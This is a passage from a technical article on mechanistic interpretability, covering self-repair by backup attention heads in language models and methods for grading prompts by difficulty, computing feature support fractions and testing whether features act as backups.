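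Nobody has fully identified the signal that suppresses the backup heads. It must come from some part of the name movers' output other than the part that directly raises the right name's logit. When the researchers removed the logit-raising part from the change that the backup heads received, most of the heads responded much as before.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups respond to any large disturbance. They searched for other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth, and found 16 close matches. Removing the name movers singled out the backup heads, but removing the matched sets did not. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a parallel result in an image model, where compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

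The evidence is weaker for the seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The increase in layer 20 looks like a second route, but McGrath and colleagues did not examine the heads inside the layer. They list what those heads respond to as an open question.

### Where the spare capacity comes from

The first proposed explanation was dropout, a training technique that randomly zeroes some of a network's internal values at each step, which discourages reliance on any one part. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggested this for GPT-2 small. However, DeepMind's Chinchilla model and the Pythia models were trained without dropout and also compensate. Dropout is therefore unnecessary, though it might still strengthen the effect. *Copy Suppression* found weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2, but the two families also differ in whether they use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score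 them at the end, so dropout may not be the reason.

McGrath and colleagues suggest an alternative explanation, "natural dropout", which they describe as conjecture. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, may occasionally break a component, and a network that can tolerate the failure would do better.

The architecture explains why deleting a block seldom severely damages the model, but not why other components compensate. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so information can pass through a block or skip it, and a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ possible paths. Deleting one block leaves half of them intact. As McGrath and colleagues recount, Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that image classifiers with this structure behave like ensembles of shallower networks, and that their layers often do not depend on one another. But if the remaining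 paths stayed the same, the model would still lose the whole of the deleted block's direct effect, so self-repair requires some of them to change.

The iterative inference hypothesis does predict such a change. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer reduces its remaining error. If several heads can do the same job, the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that makes later heads contribute less. Removing the first head also removes this signal, so a later head does the job instead.

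Rushing and Nanda present this as speculation with some support. When they added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the head's own input, the head contributed less, in proportion to how much they had added. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers began moving names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. But the hypothesis does not seem to cover every head. The researchers' informal impression was that models do not compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads, possibly because every prompt needs these heads. Circuits with several dependent steps, such as the one that passes through the S-inhibition heads, are also hard to explain as interchangeable heads improving a draft prediction.

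Plain reuse is a simpler explanation and fits well with iterative inference. The backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, so training would have favoured them even if no other component ever failed. Reuse would explain why capable heads exist, and iterative inference would explain why they contribute less when another head has already acted. Neither requires the model to have learnt to survive damage, so I am inclined to prefer them over natural dropout, at least for this circuit.

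### Changes during training and with scale

If negative heads exist to correct excessive copying, the copying should come first in training. *Copy Suppression* proposed checking this in saved checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, have since tracked the names task through the training of Pythia models and found a related sequence. Early in training, heads that copy the repeated name lead the models to favour the wrong answer. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-160M chose the right name on 32 per cent of prompts. At that step, the head that later lowers the repeated name most placed less than 1 per cent of its attention on the name's second mention. It became active as accuracy recovered. In three models, moving the head's final weights into the early checkpoint produced 35 to 68 per cent of the total improvement in the margin. This head suppresses the wrong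 name, unlike head 10.7 on the same task, but the order of events supports the idea that suppression develops in response to copying.

*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) measured how well a linear predictor could estimate an attention layer's output from the layer's input. This kind of redundancy rose from 0.52 to 0.72 between steps 10,000 and 300,000 of a GPT-2 training run. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that Pythia models first learn grammatical agreement and then concentrate the mechanism in fewer neurons. The two findings are compatible because a layer's output can become more predictable while a particular behaviour comes to depend on fewer neurons. Neither paper measured what happens after an ablation. A predictable output means that the information is already available elsewhere in the model. A backup would need that information, but another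 component may never use it.

Evidence on scale is similarly indirect. The predictability measure was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for the larger GPT-2 medium, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Self-repair appears in models from about 124 million to at least seven billion parameters. Models of similar size can differ widely. When Ahmad and colleagues reversed the core neurons and then overrode one prominent counterweight on true statements, the nine-billion Gemma model lost 31 per cent of its remaining margin, while the eight-billion Llama model lost 1.7 per cent.

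## Grading prompts by difficulty and computing support fractions

To test whether difficult prompts activate backup mechanisms in an unmodified model, an investigator needs groups of prompts that differ in difficulty and little else. The investigator then counts how often each feature appears in each group.

### Building a difficulty ladder

A difficulty ladder is a series of prompt groups, or bands, running from easy to hard. The investigator decides in advance what should make a prompt harder and changes only that. Four common choices, with invented examples, are:

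| What changes | From easy to hard | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors | A filler sentence with no names, then one, two or three wrong names | Number of tokens in the filler |
| Distance | The clue just before the question, then 20, 40 or 60 tokens earlier | Total length, by moving filler from before the clue to after it |
| Digits | Sums of two-digit numbers, then three, four or five digits | Layout, and total length through padding |
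| Rarity | Capitals of famous countries, then of obscure ones | Template, and number of tokens in the country's name |

The number of digits is the most awkward measure of difficulty, because longer numbers usually take more tokens. One alternative is to keep the length fixed and vary whether the addition requires a carry, as 47 + 38 does and 41 + 32 does not.

Prompt length matters partly because it distorts the counts. A feature that fires at random on 1 per cent of tokens will fire at least once in about 18 per cent of 20-token prompts and 55 per cent of 80-token prompts. If the hard prompts are longer, this feature will seem to respond to difficulty.

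Small changes in format can also change the task. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes several layouts of an analogy problem for Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. In one layout, the model could find the answer by adding 3 to a label, without using the analogy. In another, which had the same structure as the main prompt, the model could not answer reliably.

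Prompts that look hard to an investigator may not be hard for the model, so the next step is to measure accuracy and the average logit margin in every band. Both should fall as the bands get harder. If they don't, the bands should be built from a different source of difficulty. Accuracy in the hardest band should still be well above chance, because a model that is guessing has no successful mechanism to find. The margin compares the correct answer with only one wrong answer, so when distractor names are added, it can stay high even if one of them gets a higher logit than both. Measuring the margin against the highest-scoring wrong name avoids this.

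### Why the model's confidence cannot set the bands

Sorting a large set of prompts by the model's margin and calling the bottom quarter hard, though quicker, also sorts features by their effect. The margin is roughly the sum of the components' contributions, so features that favour the wrong answer will be concentrated in that quarter even if none of them responds to difficulty.

This circularity makes backups especially hard to find, because the more a backup adds to a prompt's margin, the easier the prompt appears. Suppose ten prompts are equally hard, and the primary pathway adds only 0.5 to the margin on each. A backup adds another 1.6 on five of them. Grading by design puts all ten prompts in one band, and the backup appears on half of them. Sorting by confidence moves the five rescued prompts, with margins of 2.1, into an easier band and leaves the hardest band with the five on which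 the backup never appears.

Using the margin to check a ladder does not cause the same problem, because the investigator has already assigned every prompt to a band and uses the average margins only to accept or reject the whole ladder.

Grouping prompts by success or failure has a similar drawback. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compared features in GPT-2 small on names-task prompts the model got right with those on prompts it got wrong. One feature, which responds most to words such as "to" and "unto", had an average activation of 2.75 on successes and 1.19 on failures. The feature may have helped the model succeed, or it may have responded to wording that made the task easier for other reasons.

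Filtering out wrong answers can bias a ladder too. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, traced only prompts the model answered correctly, so that their graphs would describe successful computation. In a hard band, this filter may favour prompts on which the primary pathway worked. It is safer to count features separately for correct and incorrect prompts and report the number of prompts in each group.

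### What a support fraction counts

For a feature f and a difficulty band d, the support fraction is

s(f, d) = (prompts in band d on which f meets the criterion) / (all prompts in band d)

"Support fraction" is not an established term in interpretability research, and no published paper appears to define it. It is simple to calculate, but its value depends heavily on the criterion used.

The loosest criterion is that the feature is active somewhere in the prompt. "Active" can mean any value above zero, but Friedman and Song (2026) show in *Circuit-Diff* that this can be misleading. They edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compared the attribution graphs before and after. Across 500 edits, 94.4 per cent of the edited model's graph counted as newly present. When they kept only features whose change in activation was larger than 99 per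 cent of the changes on control prompts about unedited facts, 14.0 per cent remained. A ladder needs a similar threshold, based on how much features vary across prompts of equal difficulty.

A second criterion is that the feature survives pruning in an attribution graph of the kind that Ameisen and colleagues build. A common pruning rule keeps the smallest set of features that accounts for at least 80 per cent of the influence on the output, so whether a feature survives depends on the influence of the other features. If five features have influences of 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4, the rule keeps the first two. If the strongest falls to 12 on a hard prompt and the others stay the same, the rule keeps the first three, so the feature with an influence of 10 enters the graph even though its own influence has not changed.

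The causal criterion is that ablating the feature changes the margin by some minimum amount, such as 0.1. This criterion is the most relevant to backups, but it also requires the most compute. Testing 3,000 features on 80 prompts would take 240,000 ablated runs, so it makes sense to screen features by activity or by graph and ablate only a shortlist. Friedman and Song also report that changing one feature at a single position rarely affects the answer's logit much, because the dictionary splits a concept across several features. A causal fraction near zero may therefore mean that the investigator should have ablated a group of features.

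Setting a feature to zero has an effect only if the feature was active. With this kind of ablation and an activity threshold of zero, the causal fraction therefore cannot exceed the activity fraction. The graph fraction can be higher or lower than the causal fraction. A feature may remain in the pruned graph even though later components compensate when it is ablated. A feature may also matter without appearing in the graph if it works by changing attention patterns, which these graphs treat as fixed.

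The following invented table shows how much the criteria can disagree. Each band has 20 prompts, and band 4 is the hardest.

| Feature | Criterion | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Active | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | In pruned graph | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | Ablation matters | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Fading primary | Active | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
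| | In pruned graph | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| | Ablation matters | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Hardest band only | Active | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| | In pruned graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| | Ablation matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Ablation shows that the primary feature matters on 18 of the 20 easiest prompts but only 4 of the hardest, even though its activity hardly fades. The hard-only feature matters on just 2 of the hardest prompts, so it cannot by itself keep the model's answers right, although it is active on 12 of them and looks like a strong candidate for a backup by activity alone.

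Real components can also take part at every difficulty level while their effect changes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used letter-string puzzles with one, two or ten worked examples. Two attention heads ranked near the top at every step. As examples were added, the causal score of one rose from 0.81 to 2.20 to 4.11, and that of the other from 10.6 to 11.0 to 17.3. If fewer examples make a puzzle harder, both heads lose influence as difficulty rises, but counting only whether they took part would show no change. The study does not cleanly isolate difficulty, because extra examples also make the prompt longer and the researchers analysed only correctly answered prompts.

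An investigator should therefore report the average size of the activation or ablation effect alongside the fraction.

### Similar measures in published work

The closest published measure is the mean presence rate in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), calculated over attribution graphs for 100 prompts per concept. These graphs explain the score of a linear probe, not the model's choice of next token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the model's internal activity. In Gemma-2-2B, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

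How often a feature appears in Palit and colleagues' graphs can be a poor guide to what it detects or how much it affects the probe's score. One feature appeared in 87 of 100 sentiment graphs, but it fired almost equally on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detected that the text was a review. Three truthfulness features fired on only 14 to 21 of 100 prompts, yet shifted the probe's score sharply when they did. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that counting whether a feature is present ignores how strongly it activates.

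Another feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none for prompts that needed only a memorised fact. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", a way of phrasing questions that was common in the reasoning set. The split is far too large to be chance, and an investigator could easily mistake it for an effect of difficulty. The two sets came from different question collections, and a ladder with a fixed format is meant to avoid such differences in phrasing.

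Mao and colleagues instead counted how often each feature appeared in the top 20 across graphs. They studied how language models store and use memories of past conversations, and built 200 graphs for each of three operations: extracting a fact, deciding how to update the store, and answering from it. In the eight-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, a group of late-layer features for extracting facts appeared in 45 of 60 held-out graphs. A top-20 list has the same weakness as pruning, because a feature can enter it when others drop out.

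Mao and colleagues used recurrence only to choose candidates. They then set the ten most recurrent features to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing random active features from the same layers. For fact extraction in the eight-billion-parameter model, the two effects on the probability of the model's top answer differed by 0.22. A ladder could use the same control, since removing any ten active features may worsen performance somewhat on a difficult prompt.

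Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, asks whether a feature behaves consistently across related prompts. The method creates new prompts with the same sentence structure but different content, and excludes features that meet the conditions for their assigned role on fewer than 60 per cent of them. With five prompts, a feature passes if it meets the conditions on at least three. Passing on three is weak evidence of stability, because three out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Friedman and Song, who adapted the method, report that the released code omits this filter.

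Friedman and Song's own software pools a feature's scores over m phrasings of one fact, using a power mean:

M = ((1/m) × Σ score^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Friedman and Song call the result "breadth" when ρ is ½ and "peak" when ρ is 2. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1, but the first has a breadth of 1 and a peak of 1, while the second has a breadth of 0.25 and a peak of 2. A feature that appears only on hard prompts should have a high peak and a low breadth, but so would one that appears on a single easy prompt. Neither average shows which prompts produced the score, whereas support fractions show this by difficulty band. Friedman and Song released these averages without evaluating them.

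They also counted how often features recurred across edits. One feature ranked among the top 15 in 12 of 25 edits, most of them about unrelated facts, and they suspect it tracks the editing procedure. The equivalent check for a ladder of graded prompts is to look for the same feature on hard prompts from an unrelated task. If it appears there too, it is less likely to be a backup for the behaviour under study.

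### How many prompts a claim needs

A support fraction of zero does not mean that a feature never appears. If it appears on none of n prompts, the highest true rate compatible with that result, at one-sided 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 45 per cent for 5 prompts and 14 per cent for 20, and it takes 59 prompts to bring it down to 5 per cent. Claiming that a feature is absent from easy prompts therefore requires dozens of easy prompts, even though the hard ones are more interesting.

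The other danger is luck among many candidates. Take a feature that is active on 20 per cent of prompts regardless of difficulty, and a ladder with 4 hard prompts and 16 easier ones. The probabilities are:

- at least 3 of the 4 hard prompts: 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 0.027
- none of the 16 others: 0.8¹⁶ = 0.028
- both together: 0.00077, or about 0.08 per cent

With 3,000 such features, about two would show this pattern by chance. If the features were independent, the probability of finding at least one would be about 90 per cent. These results don't depend much on the features being active on exactly 20 per cent of prompts. The probability that a single feature shows the pattern peaks at about 0.09 per cent, when the feature is active on roughly 15 per cent of prompts, and is still about 0.07 per cent when it is active on 10 per cent.

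This ladder is too small for even a perfect pattern to pass a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that random labelling would put a feature's appearances in the hard band. For a feature that appears on all 4 hard prompts and none of the others, that probability is 1 in 4,845, or 0.02 per cent. The Holm correction requires the strongest of 3,000 results to have a probability of at most 0.05/3,000, or 0.0017 per cent.

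Four bands of 20 prompts would do much better. A feature that appeared on 8 of the 20 hardest prompts and none of the other 60 would pass, because the probability of that pattern arising by chance is about 0.0004 per cent. One that appeared on 7 would narrowly fail. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives a real example of the problem. The difference in its "to" and "unto" feature was about one standard deviation on the full set of prompts but was not significant after Holm correction on a smaller subset, and the paper treats the finding cautiously.

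### Shuffled labels and held-out prompts

These calculations treat features as independent, but features in a model often fire together. If ten of them respond to the same word, and that word happens to occur in three hard prompts, all ten will look like candidates. Shuffling the difficulty labels accounts for this:

1. Record which features meet the criterion on which prompts.
2. Count the features that pass the chosen rule, such as at least 40 per cent support in the hardest band and none elsewhere.
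3. Reassign the difficulty labels at random, leaving the record of features unchanged, and count again.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and compare the real count with the shuffled ones.

If the real ladder produces 12 candidates and the shuffled ladders average 9, most of the 12 are probably due to chance. If the shuffled ladders average 0.5, most are probably linked to something that changes with the labels. When each hard prompt is a modified version of an easy one, the investigator should shuffle labels only within those matched sets, so that differences between the underlying names or facts don't get mixed in. Palit and colleagues used 200 shuffles to check that the shape of a graph predicted the accuracy of its probe, but not to test for the presence of single features.

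After choosing candidate features on one part of the ladder and fixing the threshold and the rule, the investigator measures the same features on held-out prompts that played no part in the choice. In the 20-prompt example, a feature that passed by chance would have only a 0.08 per cent chance of repeating its pattern. But a real feature could easily fail too. One with a true rate of 60 per cent on hard prompts and zero elsewhere would appear on at least 3 of 4 new hard prompts only 48 per cent of the time. It is better to make the held-out bands larger and report the fractions in them than to apply the same strict rule twice. The held-out fraction will also tend to be lower than the original one, because choosing the most striking features favours those whose first result was partly lucky.

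The split should keep related prompts on the same side. Mao and colleagues divided their graphs 70/30 within each operation without grouping them by underlying question, so prompts from one conversation could fall on both sides. In a names task, the held-out prompts should use new names and new templates. A harder test also changes the source of difficulty. If a feature appeared when the investigator added distractors, the graded held-out prompts can instead increase the distance to the clue. A feature that only responds to extra names should then disappear, while one that helps whenever the primary pathway is weak may reappear.

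## Interpreting a feature that appears only on the hardest prompts

Suppose that, in a names task, a feature appears in the pruned attribution graphs of 60 per cent of the hardest prompts and none of the easier ones, and that this pattern passes the checks for chance and holds on new prompts. The feature may belong to a backup that takes over because the primary pathway works badly on the hard prompts. But at least five other explanations would give the same support fractions, so the investigator has to intervene on the model to choose between them.

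### Five rival explanations

A feature that appears only on the hardest prompts may handle an extra subtask in those prompts rather than act as a backup. In addition problems, for example, a feature that handles carrying will appear only when there is something to carry. To test for this, an investigator can look for prompts that include the subtask but that the model still answers with a large margin. A subtask feature should also appear on those prompts, while a backup should be inactive, provided that the large margin comes from the primary pathway.

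Changing a task's complexity or wording often changes the circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on a related variant's prompts, for 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. Transfer in only one direction could mean that one variant adds a subtask, since a circuit for three-name prompts might contain everything a two-name prompt needs. Rai and colleagues point out that it could also mean the variants use distinct mechanisms that partly overlap. A backup could also explain it, since a circuit found on hard prompts could contain both the weakened primary pathway and its replacement.

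One of their tasks resembles a difficulty ladder. The prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of them. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for the first object listed scored 0.93 on prompts about that object, where 1 would match the full model, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The change is more gradual across the positions in between, with the overlap between circuits falling as the positions get further apart. An investigator who compared only the first and eighth positions might conclude that the model switches mechanism.

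*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) studied a similarly graded set of prompts, using Boolean expressions of increasing length and depth. It argues that a change of circuit can be desirable if the harder expressions have a different structure. An investigator therefore needs some account of what the hard prompts require before treating a new feature as a sign of trouble in the primary pathway.

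The feature may instead respond to uncertainty, or to an error earlier in the network, without helping to find the answer. *HyperLens* (2026) tracked how models' confidence develops from layer to layer and found more refinement on hard tasks than on easy ones in nearly every comparison. A feature that responds to an unsettled prediction could therefore appear mainly on hard prompts, but it should also appear on unrelated tasks where the prediction is equally unsettled. Ablating this feature should barely change the margin between the right name and the wrong one, or might even raise it, whereas ablating a backup should lower the margin.

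Length and rare words are the most familiar confounds. Adding the same filler or rare words to easy prompts, without making them harder, should activate a feature that responds to either. Wording and name order can matter too. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 prompts for the names task, with 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma-2-2B only weakly by either. If the hard set happens to include more prompts with one name order, it may activate different parts of the network for that reason alone.

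Franco and colleagues also found different heads doing similar work in different groups of prompts. Features can divide work in this way if a sparse dictionary splits one concept in two, perhaps into "a name in a short list" and "a name in a long list". The long-list feature would then appear only on hard prompts and do the job that the short-list feature does on easy ones. If the support fraction becomes flat when the two features are counted together, that suggests a split. Ablation is a better test, because removing the short-list feature on easy prompts should activate the long-list feature if it is a backup, but not if the two features come from a split.

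A feature may also be rare because it represents a particular name or fact. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for features that recur across names-task prompts in Gemma-2-2B. They took the top tenth of the features they scored on each prompt and found 256 that were in this group on at least half of the prompts. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each prompt's own top tenth made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison is uneven, since a prompt's own top tenth contained at least 1,000 features. But if the conclusion is right, many features that carry the answer will appear on only a few prompts, whatever the difficulty. Using the same names in every band rules out this explanation.

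Li and Subramani also checked whether a finer dictionary makes features less likely to recur. With four times as many features, recurrence stayed the same on the names task and on a colour-matching task, and fell slightly on addition. So splitting doesn't seem to be the main reason so few features recur on these tasks, though it could still explain why a particular feature doesn't recur.

The last possibility is a pruning artefact, in which a constant feature enters the graph only because the primary pathway's share of the influence has shrunk. An investigator can detect this by checking whether the feature's activation and its influence before pruning are about the same on easy and hard prompts.

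Pruning can also create apparent differences when several connections are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a simple copying task with words from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained connections that the others lacked, which could be mistaken for an extra mechanism for harder material. But connections found in only one band also improved performance in the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits.

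The researchers call this "phantom specialization" and think that the algorithm, which removes connections one at a time, makes arbitrary choices among redundant ones, which small differences between the prompts can change. They did not test specialization among features inside a component, so a single feature could still respond to rare words without their method detecting it. Their transfer test is still worth using. If a part of the network found only on hard prompts is equally useful on easy ones, its absence from the easy circuits probably reflects the search more than the model.

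### Three predictions of the backup hypothesis

If the feature belongs to a backup, then:

1. Ablating the primary pathway on easy prompts should switch the feature on.
2. Restoring the primary pathway on hard prompts should quiet the feature.
3. Ablating the feature should lower the margin more on hard prompts than on easy ones.

These three predictions follow from the definition of a backup, but no published study seems to have tested all of them on a feature first noticed on hard prompts. The backup name movers, which are attention heads in GPT-2 small, support part of the first prediction, since their contribution grows when the name movers are removed. Nobody has shown that the backups contribute more on harder prompts.

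The rival explanations share some of these predictions. The table gives the simplest version of each.

| Explanation | Feature's activation on easy prompts after ablating the primary pathway | Feature's activation on hard prompts after restoring it | Margin on hard prompts after ablating the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Extra subtask | No change | No change | Falls |
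| Uncertainty or error | Rises | Falls | Little change, or rises |
| Length or rare words | No change | No change | Little change |
| Split feature | No change | No change, unless the restoration overwrites it | Falls |
| Pruning artefact | No change | No change | Falls by about as much as on easy prompts |

To test the first prediction, the investigator has to record the feature's activation and not just whether it appears in the graph. Ablating the primary pathway reduces that pathway's influence to zero, so a feature whose activation stays the same will account for a larger share of the remaining influence. It may then enter the pruned graph and seem to switch on. The feature must also be downstream of the ablated components, or the ablation cannot change its activation.

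The result is harder to interpret if the feature stays off after an ablation on easy prompts, because the feature could still be a backup. On a hard prompt, the primary pathway may still produce a weak or misleading output, and a backup might respond to that output but not to its complete absence. To test this, the investigator can copy the primary components' outputs from a hard prompt into the easy one. A backup that responds to such an output should then activate.

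Testing the second prediction requires the opposite exchange. The investigator runs an easy prompt and a hard prompt, then copies the primary components' outputs from the easy run into the hard one. The two prompts must have the same right answer, or the restored pathway will promote the wrong name. Even a clean result does not rule out that the feature responds to uncertainty, because restoring the primary pathway also makes the model more confident.

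The third prediction is almost automatic for a feature that is inactive on easy prompts. Setting it to zero there changes nothing, so any feature that helps on hard prompts will pass, including one that handles an extra subtask. A stricter version measures the feature's conditional ablation effect on easy prompts, meaning its effect once the primary pathway has gone. In this invented example, the feature is a backup:

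| Prompts and state of the model | Margin with the feature | Margin without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, intact | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Easy, intact | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Easy, primary pathway ablated | 1.6 | 0.9 |

A carrying feature could produce the first two rows, but it would leave the margin at 1.6 in the third because the easy prompts contain nothing to carry.

An analysis should also compare margins, not just count changed answers. If an ablation lowers every margin by 1, the model will answer a prompt with a margin of 0.8 incorrectly but still answer one with a margin of 3 correctly. Accuracy would then fall only on the hard prompts, even though the component contributes equally to easy and hard ones.

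### Five analogies in Gemma-2-2B

The closest study of how a feature's importance varies with the model's confidence is small and self-published. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B* (Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) presents attribution graphs for five analogies, such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to". Each graph had 905 to 1,071 nodes, and 180 features appeared in all five, but the published breakdown by layer accounts for only 50 of them.

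The researchers then followed the strongest paths through each graph to pick out a "backbone" of nine or ten features. They suppressed these one at a time and called a feature necessary if suppressing it changed the model's next token. They used two more analogies from a larger set as a check.

| Completion | Probability of the answer | Backbone features individually necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo → Japan | 0.990 | 3 of 10 |
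| Rome → Italy | 0.974 | 4 of 10 |
| Berlin → Germany | 0.973 | 1 of 9 |
| Nairobi → Kenya (check) | 0.963 | 2 of 9 |
| Puppy → cat (check) | 0.756 | 0 of 4 |
| Teacher → school | 0.486 | 3 of 10 |
| Bird → air | 0.117 | 8 of 10 |

Alagbe and colleagues conclude that more features are individually necessary when the model is less confident, but this trend depends on the bird prompt. The four most confident prompts together have 10 necessary features out of 38, or 26 per cent. The puppy and teacher prompts have 3 out of 14, or 21 per cent, so the trend is slightly reversed between these two groups. Only the bird prompt is at the lowest level of confidence, so the effect of low confidence cannot be separated from the effect of anything else peculiar to that prompt.

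The bird prompt, "Fish is to water as bird is to", is also a questionable example of a hard prompt. The researchers list both "air" and "sky" as expected answers, so the low probability of "air" may reflect a choice among acceptable words as much as trouble with the analogy. Their test of necessity is easier to pass here, because a small disturbance can change the top token when no token has a clear lead.

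In the study's most relevant result, two features recur across the graphs, with automatically generated labels that mention "analogies or comparisons" and "comparison between two things". Suppressing either one alone changed the answer to the bird prompt but not the answers to the three capital-city prompts or the teacher prompt. This suggests that a feature can be present at every level of confidence but become individually necessary only at the lowest. If so, recording only whether a feature is present at each step of the ladder would miss the change.

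The evidence for one of these features is weak, however. Suppressing the "comparison between two things" feature changed "air" to "sky", which is still an expected answer, and suppressing a control feature that responds to code and formal text had the same effect. The evidence for the "analogies or comparisons" feature is stronger, because suppressing it produced "fish", which is an error.

The researchers also steered each feature very strongly, at a strength of −20 with a multiplier of 4, which can push the model well past the point where the feature is absent. Suppressing a whole backbone at this strength made the model repeat "of" on one prompt and print "1111" on another, which suggests general damage. The controls suppressed only one feature at a time, so they don't show how much damage suppressing any ten features would have caused.

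Suppressing four analogy features together made the model fail more consistently. All five answers changed, and the answer to each of the three capital-city prompts became "France", the country in the example. The researchers infer that each feature is redundant on its own but that the group is necessary. They suggest that well-learned associations have several parallel paths, while barely resolved predictions depend on a single fragile one.

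On the researchers' account, redundancy protects the easy prompts and is missing from the hard ones. This is nearly the reverse of the backup hypothesis, in which a hard prompt brings an extra route into use. Both could be true of the same model. If a hard prompt has weakened the primary pathway and the backup is producing the answer, nothing remains to replace the backup, so its features would become individually necessary. The analogy study does not show whether this happened or the model had no backup, because the researchers did not measure how much the primary features contributed on each prompt.

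### Easy and hard science questions

Li and Subramani compared ARC Easy with ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions from the same benchmark. This comparison has more examples and a clearer difference in difficulty. The Challenge questions require more complex inference, and Gemma-2-2B answered 57 per cent of them correctly, compared with 82 per cent of the Easy questions. In each of five models, the researchers scored components and individual MLP neurons on 1,000 examples per task and kept those that ranked in the top tenth on at least half of the examples.

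The two sets of questions used mostly the same heads and MLP layers. Depending on the model, 76 to 96 per cent of the components in either circuit were in both. For neurons the figure was 35 to 56 per cent, compared with at most 19 per cent for any other pair of tasks. The overlap between components would probably be lower if hard questions regularly used a separate set of heads.

But circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, one of the two scoring methods selected identical components for Boolean logic and the names task. With that method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the circuits of other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP layers, which probably do general work on every prompt. High overlap between easy and hard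 questions is therefore weak evidence that the model answers them in the same way.

The lower overlap between neurons is no better evidence for a backup. On the ARC tasks, the neurons that recur across at least half of the questions make up only a small part of the circuit for any one question. Similarly, recurring SAE features in Gemma-2-2B make up only 2 to 5 per cent of each question's circuit. Two sets of equally easy questions might therefore overlap just as little. Comparing two random halves of ARC Easy would give a useful baseline.

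The scoring method also misses much of what makes the hard questions hard. To score a component, the researchers compared each question with a version that listed the same answer options in a different order. Both versions require the same science, and only the letter of the right answer changes. The method therefore favours components that match the chosen answer to its letter, and a backup that helped work out the answer itself could score close to zero.

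This study also affects how to test the third prediction. Many components matter to every task, so ablating one of them may well hurt performance on hard prompts even if it is not a backup. An investigator should therefore run the same ablation on an unrelated task with a similar margin. If the loss is just as large there, the component probably contributes to tasks in general and is not a backup for the behaviour under study.

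### Names prompts that should defeat the usual circuit

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* comes closer to testing whether hard prompts recruit a backup. The usual account of the names task in GPT-2 small is that the model discards whichever name occurs twice. The researchers made this rule fail by repeating the correct name too, inserting "Mary was happy" just before the sentence in which John gives somebody a drink. In another version, "Mary" appears three times. They then searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt, using the same path patching method that had found the original circuit.

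| Prompt | Margin of the full model | Margin of the original circuit | Margin of the circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model's margin fell by almost two-thirds from the ordinary prompts to the hardest ones, so the prompts are reasonably well graded by difficulty, although the harder ones are also longer. Both new circuits contained the same 26 heads as the original. The known name movers mattered about as much as before, and no head outside the circuit had a large enough direct effect to count as a new name mover.

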